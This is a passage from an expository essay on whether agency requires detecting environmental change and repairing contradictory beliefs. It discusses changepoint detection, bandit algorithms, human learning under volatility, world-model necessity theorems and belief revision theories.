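Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a method that does not need to know the new rate. It tracks the run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change. The system doesn't know the run length, so it assigns a probability to every possible value and updates them all after each observation:

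1. For each possible run length, predict the next result using only the data from that run.
2. Observe the result, and multiply the probability of each run length by the probability it gave to that result.
3. Divide each product in two. A share $1-H$ goes to a run that is one observation longer, and a share $H$ goes to a run length of zero, which means that a change has just happened. $H$ is the hazard, the chance of a change at any given point.
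4. Rescale the numbers so that they add up to 1.
5. Forecast the next result by averaging the predictions of all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, if $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the probability that run length $r$ gave to the observed result, steps 2 and 3 are:

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t^{(r)}\,H$$

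Suppose the lever has paid on 80 of 100 presses, all in one regime, and the system uses $H = 0.01$, or about one change per 100 presses. It treats every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely in a new regime. Before the next press, it gives the old regime a 99% probability. The lever then fails five times in a row, and that probability falls after each failure, to 97%, 90%, 73%, 44% and 18%.

By then the most probable run length is five, at 59%, which puts the change just before the first of the failures. The system now estimates a 0.27 probability that the next press will succeed. A system that averaged all 105 presses would still estimate 0.76.

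Page's test either raises an alarm or doesn't, but a system that uses run lengths can act directly on the 44% without having to decide whether a change has happened. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) builds the same calculation into a program that chooses among several levers.

Adams and MacKay ran the method on 4,050 measurements that engineers took while drilling a well. The readings reflect the layers of rock, and the run length dropped to zero when the readings shifted abruptly. They also ran it on three years of stock market returns and on the dates of British coal-mining disasters. The list of possible run lengths grows with every observation, but a program can drop the very improbable ones. The method also assumes that each regime is unrelated to the one before, which is a more serious limitation. If the lever went back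 to paying 80%, the system would have to relearn that rate from nothing.

### Forgetting instead of detecting

A system can also cope with change by gradually forgetting old results, without ever working out whether anything has changed.

A system that averages all its past results equally adapts more slowly as its history grows. If 80 of its first 100 presses succeeded and the payoff then falls to 20%, its average takes another 100 presses to fall to 50%. After 1,000 presses at the old payoff, it would take another 1,000. The Q-learning system avoids this because its learning rate $\alpha$ is fixed. For a single lever, a result from $k$ presses ago has a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$, so older results count for less. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate falls on average from 0.8 to below 0.5 within seven presses of the change.

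Forgetting makes the estimate noisier, because the system relies on less data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.09 when the lever steadily pays out on 80% of presses. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the estimate falls below 0.5 in only two presses, but the standard deviation is about 0.17. Page's test has much the same trade-off, with false alarms in place of noise.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied two ways for a system that chooses among several levers to forget old results. Both modify a standard method called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which adds a bonus to each lever's average payoff and picks the lever with the highest total. The bonus is larger for levers the system has tried less, so the system returns to them from time to time. Discounted UCB gives less weight to older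 results, and sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent plays. In both versions, the evidence about a neglected lever shrinks, so its bonus grows until the system tries it again.

In one simulation of 10,000 plays, the first lever paid with probability 0.5 and the second with 0.3. The third paid with probability 0.4, except between plays 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid with 0.9. Ordinary UCB did best at first. It also switched quickly to the third lever when that lever improved, because it had tried the lever so rarely that the bonus was still large. But when the third lever got worse again, UCB took a very long time to return to the first. Both forgetting versions took much less time.

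In a second simulation, the payoff of one lever rose and fell smoothly, while the other always paid with probability 0.5. The forgetting versions of UCB followed the cycles, but ordinary UCB did not. A detector of abrupt changes would have had nothing to detect here because the payoff changed gradually.

Garivier and Moulines also proved that preparing for change makes a system do worse when nothing changes. They measured regret, the shortfall between the reward a system collects and what it would have collected by always playing the best lever of the moment. If nothing ever changes, good methods have a regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays $T$. But any method that achieves this has a regret of at least the order of $T/\log T$ in some changing environment, which is nearly as bad as never adapting. To avoid that, a system has to keep testing levers that look worse,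 which wastes plays whenever they really are worse.

The forgetting methods come close to the best possible regret, but only if someone sets the rate of forgetting well. Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of

$$\tau = 2B\sqrt{\frac{T \log T}{\Upsilon_T}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $\Upsilon_T$ is the number of changes. For 10,000 plays with rewards of at most 1, this gives a window of about 430 plays if there will be two changes and about 60 if there will be a hundred. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how often the environment will change.

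The main argument against making change detection a requirement for agency is that a system can adapt by forgetting instead. A system that forgets will change its policy when its actions have new effects, so it can meet the causal definition of an agent without representing the change. Forgetting also works in practice. For example, the program described in *Agent57* (2020), which outperformed the human benchmark on Atari games, uses a simplified sliding-window UCB.

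A system with a fixed window doesn't detect change, because it discards old results at the same rate on a day when the lever breaks as on a day when nothing happens. One could argue that the window's length already represents change, but it reflects only the designer's estimate of how often changes come on average.

Detecting a change, unlike forgetting, can let a system revise its expectations about options it hasn't retried. Suppose two levers run on the same power supply, and the first stops giving rewards. A system that infers a possible power cut has reason to lower its estimate for the second lever before pressing it again, while a system that only forgets has to test each lever separately.

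### How people learn when the rules keep changing

People seem to adjust how quickly they learn to match how often their environment changes. In an experiment reported in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. One colour was correct on each trial, and numbers on the screen showed the reward for each colour if correct. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

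Participants had higher learning rates in the volatile phase. Behrens and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner that estimates the payoff probability, the volatility (how quickly that probability changes) and how likely the volatility is to stay constant. Its learning rates were close to people's in both phases. Behrens and colleagues report that it also predicted 87% of participants' choices, although they had not fitted its learning rate to anyone's behaviour. A model with one fitted learning rate per person predicted 85%, and a model with a separate rate for each phase predicted 86%, so the ideal learner's advantage was small. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, average learning rates also rose with volatility, from 0.39 with none to 0.55 with low and 0.75 with high volatility.

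These results don't by themselves show that people track change. Heilbron and Meyniel (2019), in *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans*, found that a learner with a fixed rate of forgetting shows the same pattern. Their learner counts successes and failures, shrinks both counts by a fixed fraction on every trial, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

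Suppose the counts shrink by a tenth each time, which keeps their total at 10, and the current estimate is 0.8. A success then moves the estimate by about 6% of the prediction error, and a failure moves it by about 9%, because the imaginary results always pull the estimate towards 0.5. When the payoff drops from 80% to 20%, failures become common, so the average learning rate appears to rise from about 6.5% to 8.3%, even though nothing in the learner has changed.

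The effect is smaller than in a learner that tracks changes, but it has the same form. This similarity makes some findings hard to interpret. For example, *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reported that rats had higher learning rates in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten. The problem is less serious for *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, in which 96 people reported their estimates after every observation, so the researchers could compare each adjustment with the best possible one. For probabilities, people's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the best possible estimates.

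Heilbron and Meyniel designed a better test. Their 23 participants observed long sequences of two stimuli, A and B. One probability determined how often A followed A, and another determined how often B followed B. Both probabilities changed at the same unpredictable moments, and the participants knew this. Occasionally, they estimated the probability of the next stimulus and rated their confidence in the estimate.

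Suppose that in a sequence of As and Bs, A has rarely followed A, and then seven As appear in a row. A learner that suspects a change should become less sure about what follows B, even without new evidence about B. A learner that only forgets has no reason to lose more confidence about B after a surprising run of As than after an unsurprising one. People's confidence about B dropped more after surprising runs, as change tracking predicts. This is good evidence that people can represent a change as such, at least when told to expect changes.

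Some models fall between forgetting and detecting. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) describes a learner that corrects its estimate of the payoff after each error and uses a second rule of the same kind to correct its estimate of the volatility. It can learn how quickly its environment is changing without identifying when any particular change happened.

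### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguish two reasons why a prediction can fail. Someone who checks the weather forecast every morning knows that it is sometimes wrong, and this known unreliability is expected uncertainty. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the forecasts suddenly become much worse, perhaps because El Niño has begun, and the person may then predict the weather better by looking at the clouds.

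In the task they analyse, several coloured arrows point left or right before a light appears on one side. One colour predicts the side with a certain reliability, and the others are irrelevant. Without warning, the experimenter can change which colour matters and how reliable it is. Yu and Dayan propose that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, here the estimated chance $u$ that the relevant arrow is wrong. Norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline) signals unexpected uncertainty, here the doubt $c$ about whether that colour is still the relevant one. In their model, a learner should assume that the colour has changed if

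$$c > \frac{u}{0.5 + u}$$

If the arrow is wrong only 1% of the time, a 2% doubt that the rules still hold is enough to infer a change. If it is wrong 15% of the time, the doubt has to exceed 23%, and at 30% it has to exceed 37.5%. The more often a good predictor fails, the weaker one failure is as evidence that the rules have changed. In Yu and Dayan's simulations, the model tracked the changes well, and most of its false alarms came when the arrow was unreliable.

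Yu and Dayan use the same idea to explain an experiment with rats in a maze. The correct route at first depended on spatial cues and then, without warning, on visual ones. Rats given a drug that raises norepinephrine switched sooner than the others. They argue that the drug made the rats quicker to give up the assumption that the rules stay the same, not better at learning in general. This is like lowering the alarm threshold in Page's test, and it should make the rats worse in a maze where the rules do stay the same.

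A 2016 drug study in people by Louise Marshall and colleagues supports a similar division (covered in Neuroscience News, *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*). Marshall's team proposes that noradrenaline influences learning about unexpected changes, while acetylcholine affects whether people attribute a surprise to chance or to a switch in context.

### Learning that never ends

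If the environment may always change again, a system can never safely stop learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the learning can stop. The chess program, for example, stopped learning when its training ended. Abel and colleagues want researchers also to study learning as endless adaptation. Continual reinforcement learning does this by studying problems where a system does best if it never stops learning.

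Abel and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to evaluate such systems. If no solution exists, researchers can't measure how close a system has come to it. They also leave open whether standard measures like regret still apply.

Their proposal does not make endless learning part of what an agent is. They list the question of which ingredients of an agent are necessary among the open ones, and they say that the field still has no standard model of an agent. Nor does endless learning require detection, since a fixed learning rate is enough to keep a system learning forever. (Some proofs do show that a system must track regimes in order to do well, but they concern performance.)

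Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, explicitly assign learning and the monitoring of change to intelligence instead of agency. They describe an interaction by the system's state $S$, its action $A$ and the next state $S'$, and they set three conditions for agency:

- **Choice:** the state does not completely determine the action.
- **Effect:** the action makes a difference to the next state, beyond what the current state already predicts.
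- **Asymmetry:** predicting the next state from the current state and action is not exactly as hard as working out the state and action from the next state.

For intelligence, a system must also learn, monitor itself and adapt, which here means changing what it can sense, do or bring about. What it has to monitor is a quantity called bi-predictability:

$$P = \frac{MI(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}$$

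$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and $MI$ is how much knowing the state and action reduces uncertainty about the next state. A drop in $P$ would be a sign that the system's actions no longer have their usual effects. Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. Their examples include simulated running robots with frozen policies, which would not count as agents under the causal definition.

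The conditions for agency give odd results. A chess program that always plays the move it rates highest fails the condition of choice, but would pass if it sometimes picked a move at random. A thermostat that sometimes fails to switch on because of a loose contact also makes "choices" that have effects. The asymmetry requirement has the same problem. A system's state could be the result of a fair coin toss, its action an independent choice between two buttons, and its next state a perfect record of both. The system chooses and its choices have effects, but it isn't an agent on this definition because the record is perfect.

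Hafez and colleagues also tested a monitor based on $P$ and three related signals. When they disturbed the simulated robots, for example by increasing gravity, this monitor raised an alarm in about twice as many trials as one that tracked only the reward. This is weak evidence that it detects change better, because they give no rate of false alarms. It used four signals instead of one, and any of them could set off the alarm by moving three standard deviations from its usual level at any time in the rest of the run. Each signal had roughly 700 readings after the disturbance. If the readings were normally distributed, about two of them would be that far from the usual level by chance, even if nothing had happened to the robot.

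The distinction between agency and intelligence does not depend on these measurements. But it is a choice of definitions, so it can't show that an agent doesn't need to learn or detect change.

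## What success in changing environments requires of a system

A proof, unlike a definition, can establish what a system needs to do well. A necessity theorem starts from a standard of performance and shows that any system meeting it must carry certain information about its environment. A system carries a fact in this sense if someone who knew its whole policy could work that fact out, and the system itself need not know it. In the same way, a key carries information about its lock, because a locksmith can measure the key's cuts and work out the heights of the lock's pins.

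### The good regulator theorem

An early result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator responds to the states of some system to keep an outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, so the best regulator is the one whose outcome varies least. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. If it gave two responses to the same state and they led to different outcomes, favouring one would make the outcome vary less. If both led to the same outcome, the regulator could drop one and be simpler.

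Conant and Ashby called this rule from states to responses a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate well. But the rule can be trivial. Suppose the system is the weather, the outcome is the wind speed inside a shed, and the regulator is a person who can open or shut the door. Keeping the door shut gives still air in all weather, so no regulator can do better, and the "model" is the response "shut" for every kind of weather. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen".

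Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that each state of the system has a fixed probability. They added that if these probabilities drift slowly, the regulator needs a model that changes with them. The shed is a counterexample to this claim too, because a shut door keeps the air still in any climate, so a regulator can succeed without adapting.

### Reading causes from choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) avoids this weakness by considering only tasks in which no single policy is best in every environment. A system's utility depends on its decision and on variables in the environment, which may affect one another. A local intervention shifts the environment by changing a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value. Shifts can also be random mixtures of such interventions.

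Richens and Everitt prove that if a system has zero regret under all these shifts, its policy determines a complete causal model of the variables that matter to its utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The proof covers almost all tasks of this kind. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as one in which some variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

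The proof works by finding the points where the best decision switches. Suppose someone chooses between boots and shoes every morning. Boots are worth 1 if the garden path is wet and −1 if it is dry, and shoes are worth 0 either way. An observer knows these values but doesn't know how often the path is wet or whether the sprinkler affects that. The person always makes the best choice given what the observer announces.

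1. The observer announces that the sprinkler is off. The person wears shoes, so the path must be wet less than half the time. Call the unknown probability $p$.
2. The observer then announces a gamble. With probability $q$ the sprinkler is off and nothing else happens, and with probability $1-q$ someone hoses the path until it is certainly wet. The expected value of boots is now $q(2p-1) + (1-q)$.
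3. The observer tries different values of $q$. At low values the person wears boots, and at high values shoes. The switch comes where boots are worth exactly 0, which means that

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{2q_{\text{switch}}}$$

4. If the person switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.2$.
5. The observer repeats the procedure with the sprinkler on. The person now wears boots, so the gamble has to include covering the path to keep it dry, and the formula becomes $p = 1/(2q_{\text{switch}})$. A switch at 5/9 gives $p = 0.9$.

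Turning on the sprinkler raises the probability of a wet path from 0.2 to 0.9, so the sprinkler wets the path. The observer learned this from the person's footwear, without looking at the path.

If the person's choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.1, the switch in step 3 can come anywhere between 0.5625 and 0.6875, and the observer's estimate of $p$ can fall anywhere between 0.11 and 0.27. The observer could therefore miss an influence that changed $p$ by only a few hundredths. Richens and Everitt show that when regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. Their method can miss weak causal links, but it never adds links that don't exist. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

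The researchers tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within its permitted regret. With a permitted regret of 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method still identified the cause in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the method can work even when the agent's choices are imperfect, at least in tiny environments. The researchers calculated those choices from the true environment, so the test provides no evidence about systems that learn.

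In all these tasks, the decision doesn't affect the environment. Wearing boots, for example, doesn't dry the path. Richens and Everitt assumed this to simplify the proofs and expect that others can remove the assumption, but it matters for agency. Labelling a picture is also such a decision, so an image classifier that kept its regret low under every shift would need a causal model too, but it still wouldn't choose its labels for their effects.

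The proof also assumes that the system is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt correctly point out that this only makes the task easier. A system that copes without being told could also cope if it were told and ignored the information, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. But because of this assumption, the theorem doesn't require a system to detect the shift, just as the person in the example never has to notice that the sprinkler is on.

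It is also unclear how much of the causal model a system must hold at once. Richens and Everitt focus mainly on systems that adapt without retraining, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so they must know beforehand how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Another system might instead relearn by trial and error after each change. Its eventual choices in all the environments would together reveal the same causal model, but the system might never hold that model, because each new environment would supply the information it lacked.

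### Goals that take many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose actions do affect the environment. Each action moves the environment from one state to another with a certain probability. The system always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

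Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such system determines a world model, meaning an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ of every transition, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.75 and a system that falls up to 10% short of the best success rate, this limit is about 0.20 for goals of 11 steps, 0.065 for 101 steps and 0.020 for 1,001 steps. So a system that can carry out very long plans must contain accurate information about what its actions do, even if it often fails. It can still be badly wrong about very rare transitions, because an error that is small in absolute terms may be many times the true probability.

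An observer can again recover the probability by finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose the mouse on the icy floor, which reaches its chosen square with probability 0.75, can walk back to the middle and try again. Its goal is to try to go right 100 times and succeed either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it must commit to one option in advance. When $r$ is small, "more than $r$" is the better choice. The best choice changes to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 75, so an observer who finds the switch there can conclude that the mouse reaches its chosen square about 75% of the time.

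Systems that only pursue goals for the next step don't need a world model. If the mouse only has to be in the right-hand square after one move, it needs to know that going right is better, but not whether this works 75% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from the policy of a system that is optimal only for such goals.

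The researchers also trained systems in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these systems failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption about performance. The world models recovered from them were still fairly accurate, and the models' average error fell as the systems became able to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent machines can do without internal models because the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the system uses this information to plan. Brooks could therefore still be right that a machine needs no explicit representation of the world.

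The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it covers new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments requires more knowledge. Suppose that pressing a button always makes a lamp light up and a box grow warm. To bring about either result, a system only has to know that the button produces both. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp heats the box until somebody replaces the lamp with one that stays cool.

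### Betting on what comes next

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results from weaker assumptions. Regret only has to be low on average over a set of tests, the system may choose partly at random, and in most of the theorems it sees only part of the environment's state.

Nayebi turns every test into a two-way bet. The test names a series of actions and a possible result, and the system bets on whether the result will follow. If the result has probability $p$, the better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$, where $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ is the margin. Let $w$ be the probability that the system makes the worse bet. Each such bet lowers its chance of winning by $2m$. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, so

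$$\text{regret} = w \cdot \frac{2m}{\tfrac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

If the result has a probability of 0.9, a system with a regret of 0.05 makes the wrong bet less than 6% of the time. If the probability is 0.55, a system with the same regret can make the wrong bet more than 27% of the time. A system with low regret must therefore get the clear cases right, but it can still often bet wrong when the odds are nearly even.

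A system that can't see everything may need a memory. Suppose a lever has a good regime, in which 80% of presses are rewarded, and a bad one, in which 20% are, and it usually stays in each for a long time. Two systems have each just pressed such a lever and see an empty tray. The first had a long run of mostly rewarded presses before this one, and the second had a long run of mostly unrewarded ones. The first should predict that its next press will be rewarded, and the second should predict that it won't.

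If the systems remember only the last result, they must make the same bet with the same probability $b$. Betting that the lever will pay is wrong in the bad regime, and betting against it is wrong in the good regime, so the average probability of a wrong bet is

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-b) + b\right] = \tfrac12$$

Because the margin is about 0.3 here, a wrong bet has a regret of 0.75. The average regret over the two cases is therefore 0.375 for any choice of $b$. To do better, a system has to remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

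Nayebi calls such memory "belief-like". Control theorists already knew that keeping a probability for every possible hidden state is enough for a system to act optimally. Nayebi proves that, to do well, a system must at least distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets. The proof doesn't show that it needs the full set of probabilities, because a system that assigns a result a 60% chance makes the same bet at even odds as one that assigns it 90%. To recover the actual probabilities, Nayebi has to have the system choose between betting on the result and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

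A corollary applies the argument to mixtures of regimes. In the lever example, a system with an average regret of 0.05 can confuse histories from different regimes that call for opposite bets in at most

$$\frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.75} \approx 13\%$$

of the cases on which it is tested. As its regret approaches zero, so does this proportion. Nayebi concludes that low regret forces a system to have lasting internal variables that track the regime, and compares them to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks. (The comparison concerns what emotions do, and Nayebi makes no claim that such systems feel anything.)

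This theorem comes closest to requiring change detection, but its proof shows only that a system's memory has to differ between regimes when the difference matters. No part of the memory has to represent the regime as such. A running average of recent payoffs would be enough, because it stays near 0.8 in the good regime and near 0.2 in the bad one. A system can keep such an average without detecting changes, simply by forgetting old results.

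The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of change. Nayebi's results for fully visible environments assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. The results for partly hidden environments allow the hidden state to change, but only according to fixed rules. A lever that alternates between two regimes fits these assumptions if the regime is part of the hidden state and the chance of a switch stays the same. The lever and its regimes then count as one environment with fixed rules, part of which the system can't see. If the lever starts giving electric shocks that it never gave in the tests, the system's low regret in those tests doesn't guarantee that it can handle them.

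### From doing well to being an agent

These theorems imply that a system without the information will sometimes do badly, but it may still be an agent, just as a tourist who takes wrong turns may still be trying to get to the station. Having the information doesn't guarantee success. Richens and colleagues note that a system could learn a good world model and still fail their standard because it plans badly.

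One could try to close the gap by including adaptation in the definition of an agent. Richens and Everitt describe agents much as the causal definition does. Any system that fits this description must carry some causal information, but possibly very little. A thermostat with a switch for cooling units carries only the information that a cooling unit reverses the effect of "on". A system must have a complete causal model only if it chooses near-perfectly under every possible local shift, and no animal comes close to that. If systems can adapt to different degrees, they also need different amounts of causal knowledge.

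The results in both papers also give less support to a learning requirement than their wording suggests. Both papers state their conclusion as a claim about what a system "must have learned", but the proofs start from a policy and assume nothing about where it came from. A designer who knew the environment could write the same policy by hand, and it would contain the same model. Similarly, a newly hatched turtle's crawl carries information about where the sea lies, which the turtle got from natural selection rather than learning. Butlin and Räz therefore need another argument for requiring learning.

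A system can also carry a model without keeping it up to date. Suppose engineers train a robot on the icy floor until an observer could recover the figure of 0.75 from its policy, and then freeze the policy. If someone salts the ice and the robot now gets where it is heading 95% of the time, its policy still reflects 0.75. The robot could cope with the change if its designers had given it an input for the state of the floor or a memory of how often it has slipped recently. In either case, its weights could stay frozen because the policy would already contain a response to each kind of floor.

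This works only for changes that the training or the designers covered. Richens and colleagues accept that in many real environments nobody can learn a good enough model in advance, and conclude that a system in those environments must do some of its learning while in use.

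## How a system finds and repairs contradictory beliefs

A system that keeps learning while in use will sometimes learn something that contradicts what it already believes. (A belief here is any stored information the system relies on when choosing what to do.) In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone believes both that the library is open and that it isn't. The first belief implies that either the library is open or there is a tiger inside. Together with the second belief, this implies that there is a tiger inside.

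Contradictory beliefs can lead someone to make plans that can't be carried out together. A traveller who believes both that her flight leaves at nine and that it leaves at noon may order a taxi for seven and arrange to have breakfast with a friend at eight. Contradictory beliefs about the height of a mountain may never do her any harm. Conflicting goals can also produce incompatible plans, even if every belief is true.

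### Changing as little as possible

Suppose a woman believes that it is Tuesday ($p$) and that if it is Tuesday, the library is open (if $p$ then $q$). She walks to the library and finds it closed (not-$q$). Any two of these three beliefs could be true together, but all three can't be. She can work out by logic that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

The dominant theory of how to revise beliefs is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a belief set $K$, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. This is an idealisation, since nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on such a set. Expansion ($+$) adds a sentence, contraction ($\div$) removes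 one, and revision ($*$) adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent. Revision combines the other two:

$$K * \neg q = (K \div q) + \neg q$$

The woman first stops believing that the library is open, and then adds the belief that it is closed. The first step is harder because she can't just delete $q$. It would still follow from her other two beliefs, so she has to give up at least one of those as well. According to the principle of minimal change, she should give up no more than she has to.

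To choose between them, she needs to know which belief is more entrenched, meaning more useful for explaining things and deciding what to do. Gärdenfors thought people should usually keep a law of nature and give up a belief about a single fact when the two conflict. The table shows this idea applied to the library, leaving out the other beliefs that follow from these.

| More entrenched | What she gives up | What she now thinks | What she might do |
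|---|---|---|---|
| The opening hours | That it is Tuesday | It is some other day | Check the date and come back |
| The date | The rule about Tuesdays | The library can be closed on a Tuesday | Look up the new hours |
| Neither | Both | Only that the library is closed | Find out which belief was wrong |

In the last case she gives up more than is strictly necessary, because she has no reason to prefer one belief to the other.

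The original theory always requires the woman to accept the new information. But she might have tried a staff entrance by mistake, and later versions allow her to reject not-$q$ if her earlier beliefs are more credible. The theory also takes the order of entrenchment as given, so it doesn't explain how a system should work out that its calendar is less reliable than a notice on the door.

Minimal change can also preserve too much. The AGM model's Recovery postulate requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief that was lost with it. Suppose someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information makes them stop believing he is a criminal, so they also stop believing he is a mass murderer. Later they learn that George is a shoplifter, so they believe again that he is a criminal. Recovery then requires them to believe again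 that he is a mass murderer.

A more serious limitation for a theory of agents is that the AGM model repairs contradictions only as new information introduces them. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the model has only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence. In this model, a person who discovers that they have believed a contradiction for years would have no way to tell their good beliefs from their bad ones.

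Some theorists therefore work with belief bases, which contain only the beliefs that a person holds independently, not those inferred from them. Belief bases can be inconsistent in many ways, and a person can repair one by removing its more dispensable beliefs. Belief bases also explain why people who agree on everything may react differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, but Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy because he believes she will do so if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to.

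### Keeping a record of reasons

Abe and Bob differ in their reasons. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) described computer programs that record a justification for each belief, and a longer paper followed in 1979. According to Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a truth maintenance system works alongside an inference engine, which draws conclusions, and manages its beliefs as a network of dependencies.

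In the library case, such a program would work roughly as follows:

1. It records that "the library is open" depends on "it is Tuesday" and on the rule about Tuesdays.
2. It records that "it is Tuesday" depends on the assumption that the kitchen calendar is up to date, and that the rule depends on the assumption that the library's website is correct.
3. When the inference engine derives both "open" and "not open", the program follows these records back to the assumptions behind the conflict.
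4. It withdraws one of the assumptions, along with every belief that has no other support.
5. It stores the combination that failed, so that it does not try the same combination again.

Doyle called this method dependency-directed backtracking and reported that it performed far better than older methods. A simple backtracking program undoes its most recent choice first. Suppose it plans a trip to a library by choosing a day, then one of four routes, then one of five places for lunch, and then finds that the library is closed that day. It would try all 20 combinations of route and lunch before changing the day. A program with dependency records can change the day immediately, because the conflict doesn't depend on the route or the lunch.

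Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, doesn't have to choose an assumption to withdraw. It labels each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. In the library case, the assumptions might be that the calendar is right ($A$), the website is right ($B$) and the woman tried the correct door ($C$). "Open" gets the label $\{A, B\}$ and "closed" gets $\{C\}$. The program marks $\{A, B, C\}$ as contradictory but can still reason from any two of the three. It could then look for an action that makes sense in every case, such as phoning the library. The drawback is the number of possible combinations, which is about a million for 20 assumptions.

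Neither kind of program searches for contradictions that the inference engine hasn't derived. The records only narrow down which beliefs could be wrong. To decide between the calendar and the website, a program still needs something like entrenchment, or more evidence.

### Whether beliefs have to be coherent

Davidson gave the best-known argument that having beliefs at all involves coherence, meaning that the beliefs can all be true together. A belief's content depends partly on how it fits with other beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining will normally also believe that the ground is getting wet and that an umbrella would help. Davidson argued that an interpreter can work out what people believe and mean only by assuming that they are largely rational, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

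Suppose a woman says that it is Tuesday and also that it isn't, and neither claim has any connection with what she does or says next. According to Davidson, an observer can't find out which she believes because, without a pattern in what she says and does, there is no fact about it. On the standard theory of action, acting requires beliefs, so something incoherent enough can't act at all.

This is a constitutive requirement, but it allows for some irrationality, which Davidson accepted that people have. "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) explains irrationality by treating the mind as having parts that are each fairly coherent and can conflict with each other. Davidson thought a mind could not exist without a coherent background against which a contradiction could stand out.

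Davidson's argument is also about whether beliefs are coherent rather than whether a system can repair them. A program with twenty beliefs, all carefully checked by its designer, could be coherent without being able to find a contradiction. It would probably not stay coherent if it kept acquiring beliefs from several sources. The argument therefore supports a requirement to repair contradictions mainly for systems that learn, and only to the extent that they would otherwise become incoherent.

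### Three judges and one verdict

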